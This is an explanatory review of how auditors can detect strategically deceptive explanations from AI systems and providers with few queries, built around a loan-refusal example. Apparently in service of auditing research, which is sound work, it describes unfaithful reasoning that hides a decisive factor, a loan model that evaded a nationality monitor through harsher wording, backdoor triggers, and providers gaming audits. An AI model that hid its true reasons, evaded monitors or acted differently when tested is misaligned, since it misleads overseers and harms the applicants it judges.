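# Detecting strategically deceptive model explanations with few queries

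## What a few-query check of an explanation tests

Many AI systems give a reason along with a decision. For example, a credit model might refuse a loan and give low income as the reason, or a language model might recommend a job candidate and write out its reasoning. The reason can be false, possibly because someone profits from the falsehood. An auditor is anyone who tests for this, usually from outside and with a small number of queries. A query is one input sent to the system, together with the answer and explanation it returns.

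Suppose a lender's model refuses people because of their postcode, but every refusal letter gives income as the reason. The provider, the company that runs the model and controls what it returns, may well prefer to cite income because postcodes often correlate with race. An auditor has one refused application, which lists an income of $40,000. Studying the letter will not help, because a provider can always find an innocent rule that fits a single decision. It does help to query the model twice more, once with the income doubled and nothing else changed, and once with the original income and only the postcode changed.

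| Income doubled | Postcode changed | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still refused | Approved | Postcode decided the case, and the stated reason is false |
| Approved | Still refused | Income decided the case, as stated |
| Approved | Approved | Both count: this postcode faces a higher income bar |
| Still refused | Still refused | Something else decided it, or neither change was large enough |

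If either change leads to approval, the explanation is true but incomplete. The lender does consider income, but it requires a higher income on some streets than on others. A letter that mentions only income leaves out this difference, which an applicant could complain about.

These readings depend on the model giving the same answer to the same application every time. A conventional credit classifier normally does this, but a language model often doesn't, because it picks its words partly at random. The auditor cannot always switch the randomness off. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of tests run through providers' public interfaces, found one provider that rejects the deterministic setting. On such a system a single changed answer may be chance, so the auditor has to use more queries to repeat the same applications.

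The postcode query can also miss location's influence on a prediction. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) describes a default-risk model that no longer uses location directly but still uses commute distance, which depends on location. Changing only the location on the form doesn't change the prediction, but when a real applicant moves house, the commute distance changes and so does the prediction. The lender's auditor should therefore change the postcode together with whatever the lender computes from it.

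In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found something close to the lender's case with real applications. They gave four small open language models 8,373 US mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they carried the data of a matched white neighbourhood. The stated reasons also changed. Where that model refused both versions, it cited collateral for 39.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood ones and 25.4% of the others, although the loan-to-value ratio, the form's direct measure of collateral, was identical. In several states, a finance-tuned model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although it had no credit information. Agarwal and colleagues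 concede that the missing credit data may have inflated these effects, since a model with little else to go on may rely more on the neighbourhood. Their study did not look for intent, and its results can be explained without it.

### Mistakes, unfaithful explanations and strategic deception

Suppose the lender's software misreads an income of $40,000 as $4,000, refuses the loan, and gives low income as the reason. This is an honest mistake, since the decision is wrong but the explanation is faithful because it names what determined the output.

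Suppose the model has learned the postcode pattern from old lending decisions, and cites income because refusal letters in its training text mostly discuss income. This explanation is unfaithful, but nobody chose it for its effect on the listener. If the lender knows about the pattern, fears a discrimination suit and sets the system to cite income instead, the explanation is strategically deceptive. This means that it is unfaithful and that the system gives it because misleading the listener serves a goal.

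The definition follows that of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use much the same wording in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, and they expressly exclude errors, hallucinations and even known falsehoods told without deceptive intent.

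A false statement can be worded identically whether or not it is strategically deceptive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Before calling the statement strategic, Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way of advancing that objective, and selects the output on that basis.

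How hard this demand is to meet depends on which adversary causes the deception. If it is the lender, the goal belongs to people, and an internal email could settle the matter. If it is the model itself, the auditor has to attribute goals and beliefs to software. Smith and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a loan model whose training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries of the applications. The model ended up describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could be planning, or it could be a reflex to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely, given how narrow the training was.

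The postcode and income queries therefore directly test whether the explanation is faithful, but they hardly test whether it was meant to deceive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, instructs graders not to count a contradiction alone as deception, since a typo or a mixed-up option label can produce one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a model as lying only when it contradicts a belief it has expressed consistently under neutral questioning. In the lender's case, the corresponding evidence would be a false reason that appears when the truth would be damaging and disappears when the truth would be harmless.

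### Three forms of explanation

A system can give its reason as a list or weighting of input features, as a local rule, or as a language model's own account. Each form lets an auditor check different things.

A feature weighting gives each entry on the form a share in the decision, such as 70% for income, 30% for existing debt and 0% for postcode. SHAP and LIME, two widely used explanation programs, produce such weightings. Every weight is a claim about its feature, even a weight of zero, so if changing the postcode changes the outcome, that contradicts the weighting fairly directly.

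A local rule covers similar cases as well as the case at hand. One such rule is that the model refuses anyone with an income below $45,000 who asks for more than $200,000. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define a local rule as a region around the input paired with a simple classifier meant to imitate the model inside that region. An auditor can test the rule by finding another applicant within the region and comparing the rule's prediction with the model's decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count LIME as a local rule because its weights amount to a linear approximation around one point, but they exclude SHAP because it is unclear what region a SHAP explanation would apply to. Results proved for local rules therefore apply to only some feature weightings.

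A language model's account is prose, either a justification given on request or the reasoning that the model writes before it answers (its chain of thought). It doesn't mark out a region or assign weights, so someone has to judge whether it cites a factor as a reason or only mentions it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application. One sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed the decision, but the model never cited religion in its reasoning. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version of the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

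An explanation of this kind can pass several tests and still fail the most important one, which is whether the reason it gives caused the decision. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which studies text classifiers that an attacker has tampered with, separates three questions: whether an explanation has a basis in the input, whether the text it cites supports the decision, and whether that text caused the decision. The lender's letter does well on the first two because the income is on the form and low income is a sensible ground for refusal. The paper's checks gave a strong signal on the first question and a partial one on the second, and the paper leaves the third open.

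### Access, probes and measures

The lender's auditor has black-box access, meaning they can submit applications and see the decisions and reasons, but not the model's weights or internal activations. A probe is a query sent to test the system, such as the application with the altered postcode. A canary is a probe whose honest answer the auditor already knows from another source. Suppose a volunteer applied through the lender's public website last month and was refused, and the auditor now submits the same application during the official audit. An approval would suggest that the lender treats audits differently from customers, provided the model has not changed since. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses canaries this way, taking the known answers from the provider's public interface or from paid human labellers.

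Any check will sometimes flag honest responses, and the share it flags is its false-positive rate. If 100 refusals really were based on income and the check flags four of them, the rate is 4%. Even at that rate, most flags can be wrong when false reasons are rare. Suppose the lender gives a false reason in 10 of 1,000 refusals and the check flags eight of those 10. It also flags about 40 of the 990 honest refusals, so about five in six flags are wrong.

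Many checks return a score instead of a verdict, and AUROC summarises how well the score sorts true reasons from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal with a false reason scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal with a true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to tell whether a developer had reported a small classifier's real answer or its answer to some other input. Given only the yes-or-no answer, the detectors reached about 0.50, as expected, since the word "refused" looks the same whichever application it belongs to. A language model's reply gives detectors more information. Using the question and the reply text, detectors of instructed lies reached between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Those figures are for the kind of lie the detectors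 had trained on. Even with full access to the models' internals, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds, so an AUROC measured on one kind of deception is weak evidence about another.

Coverage is the share of the system's uses, topics or inputs about which the audit can support conclusions. An audit of the lender that submits only applications from first-time buyers in one city can't show how the lender treats anyone else, however clean its results. The mortgage study has a similar gap because Agarwal and colleagues could not find a comparable white neighbourhood for about 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in Texas.

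### Why queries are scarce

Cost is the most obvious limit, because many providers charge per call and thorough methods make many calls. Mazhar and Galhotra estimate that SHAP needs about 2.5 million queries to cover 240 test cases, while their own method needs 6,240 to 31,200. Rate limits, which cap the calls a user may make in a given period, also slow the work, and the auditor may not know what they are. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, one provider published its quota precisely enough to predict the first blocked call, while two others sent no quota information.

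The provider's consent matters as well. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that they would prohibit research on breaching the models' safeguards and leave it unclear whether other legitimate research is allowed. Official investigations can be tightly limited too. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only external inquiry was by three researchers, who worked for six days on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

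Even an auditor with money and permission has reason to use few queries, because a run of similar ones can reveal the audit. A lender that receives thirty applications in one afternoon, identical except for the postcode, can infer that someone is testing the effect of postcode. A company can use such knowledge to change what the auditor finds, as Meta's handling of Japanese regulators shows. The regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names most used in those searches, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Meta replied that this was not misleading because the ads were removed from its platforms altogether. Whatever the motive, the regulators' sample was no longer representative.

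### Catching a deception and certifying that there is little of it

An auditor may want to show either that the lender gave a false reason at least once or that it rarely does. A handful of queries can be enough for the first. The religion example from Arcuschin and colleagues takes two queries, plus some repeats to rule out chance, to show that the written reasoning left out something that changed the decision in that case. To show that religion shifts Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions in general, they tested two versions of each of 2,500 applications and found a 3.7 percentage point difference in approval rates. In twenty pairs, an effect of that size would produce less than one net change of decision on average.

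Certifying is harder still, because the only evidence is that the checks found nothing. Suppose the auditor checks twenty randomly chosen refusals, every check is perfectly accurate and the lender suspects nothing. The auditor will catch a lender that gives false reasons in one refusal out of five about 99% of the time. If the rate is one in ten, the auditor has about a 12% chance of missing it, and if it is one in a thousand, the auditor will almost always miss it. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred, the auditor needs to check about 300 refusals and find no false reasons.

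The two goals are also sensitive to different errors. An accusation depends on the false-positive rate and hardly at all on coverage, since one proven case is enough wherever it was found. A certificate depends on coverage and on how many deceptions the check misses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that certifying local rules can take prohibitively many queries. They regard a pass as necessary for trust but not sufficient, because a rule can match the model closely throughout its region and still mislead in some other way.

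## Stating what the adversary knows and can change

The result of an audit depends on what the lender can do once the queries start to arrive, whether the auditor wants to accuse the lender or clear it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a lender that can write any letter for any application to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason they are likely to accept, such as their shoes. The researchers proved that a customer with only one such explanation cannot show that it is false, and they measured how much several queries help.

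### Why nobody can refute a single explanation

Le Merrer and Trédan make generous assumptions in the customer's favor. The service must always supply a reason, and the reason must concern this customer and fit the decision. They also read each explanation as a general rule. If the refusal letter gives an income below $45,000 as the reason, the lender is claiming that it refuses everyone with an income below that amount. The customer can check that her own income and refusal fit the rule, but she can't check how the lender treats everyone else the rule covers.

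The lender can exploit this gap. It decides by postcode, then explains a different rule that ignores postcode but gives the same decision for this applicant. Such a rule always exists. For example, a rule could refuse anyone with her exact combination of income and debts and approve everyone else. Usually there are many such rules. Reversing the decisions of any postcode-blind rule that approves her gives one that refuses her, so half of all postcode-blind rules agree with the lender about her. The resulting letter can match an honest lender's letter word for word.

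A second query can expose the lender, because its substitute rules may conflict. If two applications differ only in postcode and the lender refuses one and approves the other, no single rule that ignores postcode can give both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. The explanations also contradict each other. In their example, a club tells a disguised guest of 62 that it doesn't admit people in disguise, and tells a disguised guest of 49 that it does.

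They count a classifier as legitimate only if changing the forbidden features never changes its decision. Every other classifier therefore has at least one incoherent pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. An auditor who could try every possible input would always find such a pair, but finding none among a sample of inputs doesn't prove that none exists. The definition also ignores proxies, so if postcode were forbidden, a lender could use commute distance instead and its classifier would count as legitimate.

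Contradictions of this kind require explanations that work as rules, and a language model's prose seldom states a rule. In the loan example involving religion, Claude Sonnet 4's two accounts of the same debt don't strictly contradict each other, although the changed decision still shows that religion mattered. The result about single explanations also applies to prose explanations, because looser explanations are easier to fake.

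### How often an inconsistent pair turns up

Le Merrer and Trédan measured the chance of finding a pair using records of 1,000 German bank customers, each with 24 features and a label of good or bad credit risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on this data and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 customers not used in training, gave each one the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the verdict changed.

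These swaps rarely changed the verdict. Swapping only sex and status changed it in 0.27% of cases, and swapping only the foreigner feature, which had the largest effect of the four, changed it in 2.27%. Swapping all four at once changed it in 4.25%. Le Merrer and Trédan estimate that to be 99% confident that no pair gets different verdicts, a user would have to test 160 pairs with all four features swapped, or 2,555 with only sex and status swapped. These estimates look cautious, because at a constant 4.25% chance per pair, about 106 pairs would be enough for the four-feature swap. Even so, the estimated numbers are far more than one suspicious customer could test.

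The odds of detection improve as the discrimination gets worse. Let *b* be the approval rate for the favoured group and *α* the other group's rate divided by *b*. If belonging to the disfavoured group never helps anyone, a pair that differs only in group membership is incoherent with probability *b*(1 − *α*). If a lender approves 50% of applicants from favoured postcodes, and 40% of the same applicants when they have other postcodes, one pair in ten is incoherent on average. If the rates are 5% and 4%, the ratio is still 0.8, but only one pair in a hundred is incoherent. Selective systems are therefore harder to catch with this test, even when they discriminate just as heavily in relative terms.

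All these figures take for granted that the lender answers the second application as it would have answered it anyway.

### Assumptions that few-query schemes rely on

Schemes meant to work with few queries usually assume that the provider settles its answers before it knows the probes. In their work on local rules, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg assume that one fixed classifier and one fixed explanation program handle cases drawn at random from the real population. If the provider can wait for the audit set and then choose its answers, it may need to change only a few to hide a gap. For an audit that compares approval rates between two groups, Godinot and colleagues calculate that the provider must alter at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n* answers to pass, where *d* is the true gap, *ε* is the gap that the auditor tolerates, and *n* is the size of the smaller group. With 400 queries split evenly,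 two altered answers can hide one percentage point of excess gap. If the smaller group has only 40 members, one altered answer is enough. To counter this, they propose a protocol, R²esPIR, that makes the provider answer a much larger pool of cases without learning which ones count.

Paired queries also depend on the system keeping no memory from one query to the next. If the lender keeps a log, notices that an application came in last week with a different postcode, and repeats last week's decision, it will never produce an incoherent pair. The auditor can send the two halves through different people and change the names and other small details, but then has to show that these extra differences don't matter. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops the no-memory assumption. In its model, the provider sees every audit query before answering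 any, which the paper presents as the worst case for the auditor. The auditor also can't choose later queries based on earlier answers.

Canaries and secret test customers work only if the probes look like ordinary inputs. Godinot and colleagues express this as the concealment rate, *q*, which is the share of probes that the system fails to recognise and so answers as it would an ordinary input. A provider that alters two answers out of 400 has a 0.5% chance of altering any particular canary that it fails to recognise. If *q* is 0.8, its overall chance of altering any particular canary is 0.4%. If *q* is zero, the provider alters no canaries, so adding more does not help.

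Realistic queries can make deception harder for the auditor to detect. In a second version of the German credit experiment, Le Merrer and Trédan put random values into one forbidden feature at a time, and the verdict changed in 8.09% of cases, compared with at most 2.27% for any single realistic swap. But the random values created artificial customers, which a provider might spot. The corresponding worry with language models is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to judge that someone is testing it.

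Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, assume that the provider can't tell the auditor from a customer. They study a different kind of dishonesty, in which a company sells access to a large language model but secretly runs a cheaper one, or bills for more text than the model produced. The auditor poses as a customer and reveals itself only after the provider has sent both the answer and a sealed cryptographic record of how it produced that answer. The provider therefore can't alter the record once it learns it is being audited.

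Guo and colleagues also assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries. To show why this minimum matters, they consider a check that recognises only 1% of dishonest answers and never flags an honest one. Each query then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 queries give a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider cheats on only 1% of queries, the same confidence takes about 30,000. In practice, they allow up to three flags a day in case honest answers look suspicious, which lowers the daily chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of queries to somewhat above 30%. They compensate by auditing daily for a month.

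They expect a floor because they assume the provider is rational and wants money, and running a cheaper model saves little unless the provider does it often. They exclude attacks that would raise the provider's own computing costs. The 10% figure is also an assumption, but the reasoning seems sound for a company that is cutting costs.

Assuming that a lender is rational does not rule out false explanations. A letter that attributes a loan refusal to income costs the lender no more to produce than one that attributes it to postcode, and a single truthful letter could start a discrimination suit. The lender therefore has a reason to lie whenever the truth is dangerous, even if that is rare. The penalty for getting caught might deter it, so an auditor who relies on the lender being rational should be able to name that penalty and who would impose it.

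Many checks also work only while the adversary does not know them. One check in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* scores how closely a model's summary follows the wording of the input. On news articles with one model, its AUROC was 0.749 to 0.994, but this fell to 0.365 to 0.565 once the attacker trained the explanations to pass. An auditor who uses a published method should therefore assume that the provider has read it. The auditor may still be able to keep the choice of cases, the scores and the alarm thresholds secret.

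### Knowledge that the provider does not have

An auditor with few queries needs prior knowledge, and it matters whether the provider has that knowledge too. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) assumes that the auditor knows the company's hypothesis class, the set of models from which the company's model comes. The auditor looks for queries whose answers give a close estimate of the gap in approval rates. A set of queries is *ε*-manipulation-proof if every model in the class that gives the same answers to them has a gap within *ε* of the auditor's estimate. The estimate then remains accurate to within *ε* even if the company switches models after the audit, as long as the new model belongs to the class and gives the same answers to those queries.

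This guarantee holds only if the lender gives customers the same answers it gave the auditor. Otherwise, the certificate describes a model that nobody uses. The guarantee also fails if the lender overrides individual answers by hand, because a model with arbitrary exceptions may not belong to any simple class.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a provider that gives the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Their auditor checks whether the answers are fair, meaning that both groups have equal approval rates, and whether they are believable, meaning that they fall within the auditor's prior, the set of answers an honest provider might give. The provider already knows which answers count as fair. If it also knows the prior, it can give the auditor answers that are both fair and believable and go on treating customers as before. Such answers must exist, because otherwise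 the auditor could conclude that the provider is unfair without sending any queries.

This proof holds for any prior, no matter how much data went into it. A public benchmark gives no protection against such a provider, and neither does information the provider supplied.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore give their auditor a private set of labelled cases. For the lender, these might be a few hundred past borrowers whose repayment records the auditor obtained elsewhere. The auditor accepts any answers whose distance from the labels is below a threshold, *τ*. If the provider can't see the labels, its best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as it needs to equalise the approval rates. The auditor catches it if these changes push the distance past *τ*.

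The chance of detection depends partly on how unequal the auditor's own labels are. Let *δ* be the distance from the labels to the nearest fair set of answers. If the labels already show equal rates, *δ* is zero and so is the chance of detection, because the provider's corrections never move its answers further from the labels. If *δ* equals *τ*, detection is certain. In between, the chance depends on the ratio of *δ* to *τ* and on the number of queries. The calculation treats every believable model as equally likely. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume this because an auditor normally can't tell which models are more likely.

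They also simulated audits, using models that predicted employment from US census data for Minnesota and models that judged photographs of celebrities. Even honest models disagreed with the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so providers could manipulate answers within that margin without being detected. Providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which was often the entire gap.

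Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 shrank the gap that a provider could hide towards zero in only one of four settings, where the model judged whether a person was smiling. Smiles are easy to judge, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three settings, a provider could still hide some of the gap. Credit risk looks more like those settings, since the German credit networks were right only about 77% of the time, and a lender could probably hide a good deal behind errors of that size.

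The lender's real past decisions are much more useful to an auditor than repayment records, because an honest lender should reproduce its own decisions almost exactly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues regard access to unmanipulated answers as ideal but unrealistic, although an auditor may get a few to use as canaries. These answers test only decisions. The auditor would need cases where the true reason is known to test explanations in the same way, and such cases are harder to get. An incoherent pair is probably the nearest substitute, since it at least proves that the forbidden feature mattered.

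### Three adversaries compared

The lender is a provider that edits its outputs. In other cases, someone has tampered with a model's training so that a hidden trigger controls its answers, or the model misleads people on its own. The same assumptions hold to different degrees in each case.

| Assumption | Provider who edits outputs | Attacker who planted a trigger | Model that deceives on its own account |
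|---|---|---|---|
| Answers settled before the probes are known | No, unless a protocol forces it | Yes, during training | Partly: the weights are fixed, but the model can react to signs of a test |
| No memory across queries | No, it can keep a log | Usually | Yes, if every query opens a fresh session |
| Probes look like ordinary inputs | Depends on accounts, timing and content | Achievable, but ordinary probes miss the trigger | Depends on what the prompt gives away |
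| Deception rate above a floor | Plausible if the practice is systematic | No, close to zero without the trigger | Unknown |
| Adversary does not know the check | Not if the method is public | Only if the check is newer than the attack | Only if the check is absent from its training data and prompt |
| Auditor holds private knowledge | Possible | Possible, but rarely of the trigger | Possible |
| Adversary is rational and lying is costly | Often: fines, lawsuits, lost customers | Weakly: the attacker may be long gone | No clear basis |

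A backdoor trigger is the worst case for random sampling. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* fine-tuned text classifiers so that a hidden word, phrase or sentence forced a chosen label. The tampered models were right 84% to 97% of the time on clean inputs, and the trigger worked at least 98.7% of the time. An auditor who sends ordinary probes will see a model that seems to work normally, and sending ten times as many will hardly help.

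The paper's own checks avoid this problem by screening live inputs one at a time. Whoever exploits the trigger has to send it, so the auditor doesn't need to guess it. But the auditor has to be able to intercept inputs between the users and the model, which an outside auditor seldom can. The attacker's main weakness is that, after losing access to the model, they can't adapt it to checks invented later.

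A model that deceives on its own initiative is harder to characterize as an adversary. It usually has less information than the provider, since it doesn't learn who sent a query or when unless the prompt includes this. However, its training data may well include published audit methods, and fines and lawsuits fall on companies rather than on the model. It may not even be clear that there is an adversary. For example, Smith and colleagues' loan model, which described applicants of some nationalities more harshly, may have had no plan. A cautious auditor assumes neither a floor nor rationality. The auditor can then still prove individual falsehoods, but has little basis for certifying that there are few of them.

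An auditor who can't decide which adversary to expect would have to take the worst entry in each row. That would leave almost no assumptions and no guarantee from a small number of queries.

### A statement of assumptions for the lender

Here is how an auditor might fill in the list for the lender, with invented figures.

1. The adversary is the lender. It controls every decision and every letter, and nobody has tampered with its model behind its back.
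2. The lender can change any answer after it sees the application. The audit therefore uses volunteers who apply through the public website, where an approval commits the lender to a real loan.
3. The lender keeps every application, but it does not connect two that come from different people at least a month apart. If it does connect them, a clean result from paired queries means nothing.
4. The lender fails to recognise at least 80% of the probes. This is a guess until the auditor measures it.
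5. If the lender is deceptive, it gives a false reason in at least 10% of refusals. The auditor chose this figure to fit the budget and has no evidence for it, so the audit can't rule out a lower rate.
6. The lender knows that auditors swap postcodes, because the method is public. It does not know which postcodes or which applicants this audit uses.
7. The auditor holds 30 decisions that real customers received last year and passed on. The lender has the same decisions on file but does not know which of them the auditor has.
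8. The lender wants to make money and avoid a discrimination suit. It will lie when it expects to get away with it, but it will not approve many loans that it dislikes just to confuse an audit.

The assumption about unconnected applications is probably the easiest for the lender to break. Software that matches near-identical applications also helps catch fraud, so the lender may already be running it.

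## Working out how many queries a guarantee needs

After writing down what the lender can do, an auditor still has to work out whether the query budget is large enough to learn anything. The fullest answer so far is for local rules, such as a letter stating that the lender refuses anyone who earns less than $45,000 and asks for more than $200,000. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many randomly drawn applicants an auditor needs to judge all of a lender's rules together, which can be millions. Auditors who can choose which applicants to test can catch a single bad rule with about thirty.

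### Scoring a lender's rules

*R* is the region that a rule covers, *g* is the simple classifier that applies there, and *f* is the lender's real model. For the letter above, *R* contains everyone who earns less than $45,000 and wants more than $200,000, and *g* refuses all of them.

The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in *R* for whom *g* and *f* give different results. If 1,000 applicants fit the letter's description and the lender approves 70 of them, the local loss is 7%. Common kinds of applicant count for more than rare ones because the share is calculated over the people who actually apply.

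To score the whole set of rules, the auditor picks a threshold, *γ*, and counts an explanation as bad if its local loss is at least *γ*. The explainability loss is the share of applicants who receive a bad explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg preferred this to averaging the local losses, because the average would be 5% both for a lender whose rules are all slightly wrong and for one that sends completely false rules to one applicant in twenty.

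The last quantity is the size of the regions. The local mass of an explanation is the share of the population inside its region, and the locality, *λ*, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the lender gives. An explanation whose region contains only the applicant can never be wrong, but she learns nothing from it beyond her own refusal. The simple rule would have to reproduce the entire model if the region contained everyone. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't say which size is best, and use locality only to measure how hard the audit will be.

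The auditor receives *n* applicants drawn at random from the population, each with a decision and an explanation, and estimates the explainability loss. Two tolerances define success. The first, *ε*₁, lets the auditor classify borderline explanations either way, and the second, *ε*₂, is the error allowed in the final share. If *L* with a subscript stands for the explainability loss at that threshold, the estimate has to satisfy

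*L*_{γ(1+ε₁)} − *ε*₂ ≤ estimate ≤ *L*_{γ(1−ε₁)} + *ε*₂.

If all three numbers are 0.1, a rule that is wrong for 9% to 11% of its region may count as either good or bad, and the final share may be off by ten percentage points.

### Why the auditor needs several applicants in one region

Suppose every rule at one lender is wrong for 10% of the people it covers. At a second lender, half the rules are never wrong and the other half are wrong for 20%. If the threshold is 15%, the first lender has no bad explanations, while half of the second lender's are bad.

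An auditor who compares each rule with one other applicant from its region will find a contradiction 10% of the time at both lenders, so checking more rules this way won't reveal a difference between them. With two other applicants per region, both contradict the rule 1% of the time at the first lender and 2% of the time at the second, so an auditor who checks enough pairs can tell the lenders apart.

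Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses a harder version of the same trick. They divide the population into boxes, give each box a rule that predicts one decision for everyone in it, and draw each box's error rate from one of two lists. The two lists imply different explainability losses, but their entries have the same average, as do the squares of the entries, the cubes, and so on up to a high power. If both tolerances are 0.02, for example, each list has 12 entries, and an auditor who sees fewer than 12 applicants in every box learns nothing about which list produced the errors.

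Random sampling makes it slow to collect a dozen people from one small box, and this gives the lower bound. Let *m* be the larger of the two tolerances. For any method the auditor might use, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality *λ* on which the method fails at least a third of the time whenever

*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (*m* · *λ*^(1 − *c*₁*m*)),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. As the tolerances shrink, the exponent approaches 1, so the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, *γ* to be below 1/3 and *λ* to be below *ε*₂². It also requires data that can be divided indefinitely, which is the case if some feature, such as exact income, varies continuously.

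The constants in the proof, 1/2592 and 8, make the bound weaker than it looks for regions of moderate size. With tolerances of 0.02 and a locality of one in 10,000, the formula rules out only samples of about 44 or fewer. At a locality of one in a billion, it rules out samples of up to about 700,000. The theorem is therefore alarming mainly for very small regions, and even there it shows only that some lender could defeat the auditor.

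### The price of an accurate score

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that works, along with a limit on what it costs. The auditor splits the sample in two, takes the explanations from one part, and uses the other part to test them. For each explanation, the auditor finds the test applicants who fall in its region and counts how often the rule gets them wrong. The number of samples needed is at most

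Õ(1/*ε*₂² + 1/(*λγ*²*ε*₁²)),

where the mark over the O means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors.

With *λ* = 0.01 and *γ*, *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ all set to 0.1, the first term is 100, roughly the number of explanations to test, and the second is a million. To tell a rule that is wrong 9% of the time from one that is wrong 11% of the time, the auditor has to know the error rate to within one percentage point, which takes about 1/0.01², or 10,000, applicants inside the region. If the region holds 1% of the population, getting that many takes a million applicants overall. The auditor can use the same million for every explanation, because each applicant can test all the rules whose regions they fall into.

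The missing logarithms and constants are large. With a 5% chance of failure, the full expression in the proof comes to about 108 million samples. The proof requires about 52,000 applicants per region, then adds a very large margin in case random sampling puts too few in some regions. About 5.5 million random applicants would almost certainly put 52,000 in a region of this size, so most of the 108 million is slack in the proof.

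The lower bound doesn't show that a million queries are necessary here either, since tolerances of 0.1 are well above 1/48. Worst-case guarantees often call for far more samples than are needed in practice. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which is about computing explanations, not auditing them, derives a required sample size on the order of 10¹¹ for a standard census dataset, but about 1,000 samples were enough in practice.

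A less exact question takes far fewer queries to answer. If the auditor only needs to separate rules that are wrong 5% of the time from rules that are wrong 15% of the time, *ε*₁ rises to 0.5 and the second term falls from a million to 40,000. That is still far more than a few queries, but a consumer group might collect 40,000 real refusal letters without sending the lender anything.

### How small regions can get

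The number of queries needed depends heavily on locality, so the size of the regions in real explanations matters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed a case in which the regions have to be tiny. The data have *d* features and lie on three spheres in *d*-dimensional space, one just inside the next. The model outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. An explanation may use any ball as its region and any linear rule, which splits the ball with a flat boundary.

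A flat boundary can separate a small, nearly flat patch of a sphere from the sphere just beneath it, but it cuts through a larger patch because that patch curves away. In many dimensions, a patch small enough to count as flat contains almost none of the sphere's surface. By the theorem, for any point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least one sixth of its region, or the region holds at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data.

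With ten features, the region holds one part in 19,683, so the auditor would have to go through about 20,000 random cases to find one inside it and about 200 million to find 10,000. With twenty features, it holds less than one part in a billion. The proof assumes at least five features.

This example is deliberately awkward. With ten features, the outer sphere is larger than the middle one by one part in 358,400, and few credit models would produce a different decision because of such a small difference. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that explanations of image classifiers are similarly narrow in practice, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph gives little information about any other photograph. They base this on published examples and did not measure how local real explanations are.

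They are more hopeful about tables with few columns. Anchors, an explanation program whose rules predict the same decision for everyone in a region, is designed to look for large regions in such data. The lender's letter mentions only income and loan size, so it might cover several percent of applicants. An auditor with a sample of past applications can count how many fit the description without querying the lender.

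Locality also exaggerates the difficulty when only a few regions are tiny. Because it is a minimum, one very narrow explanation can push the upper bound towards infinity, even if it applies to only one applicant in a million. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the largest number of applicants that can be chosen so that none falls in another's region. If that number is modest, applicants with tiny regions must be rare, and the auditor can tolerate errors on them.

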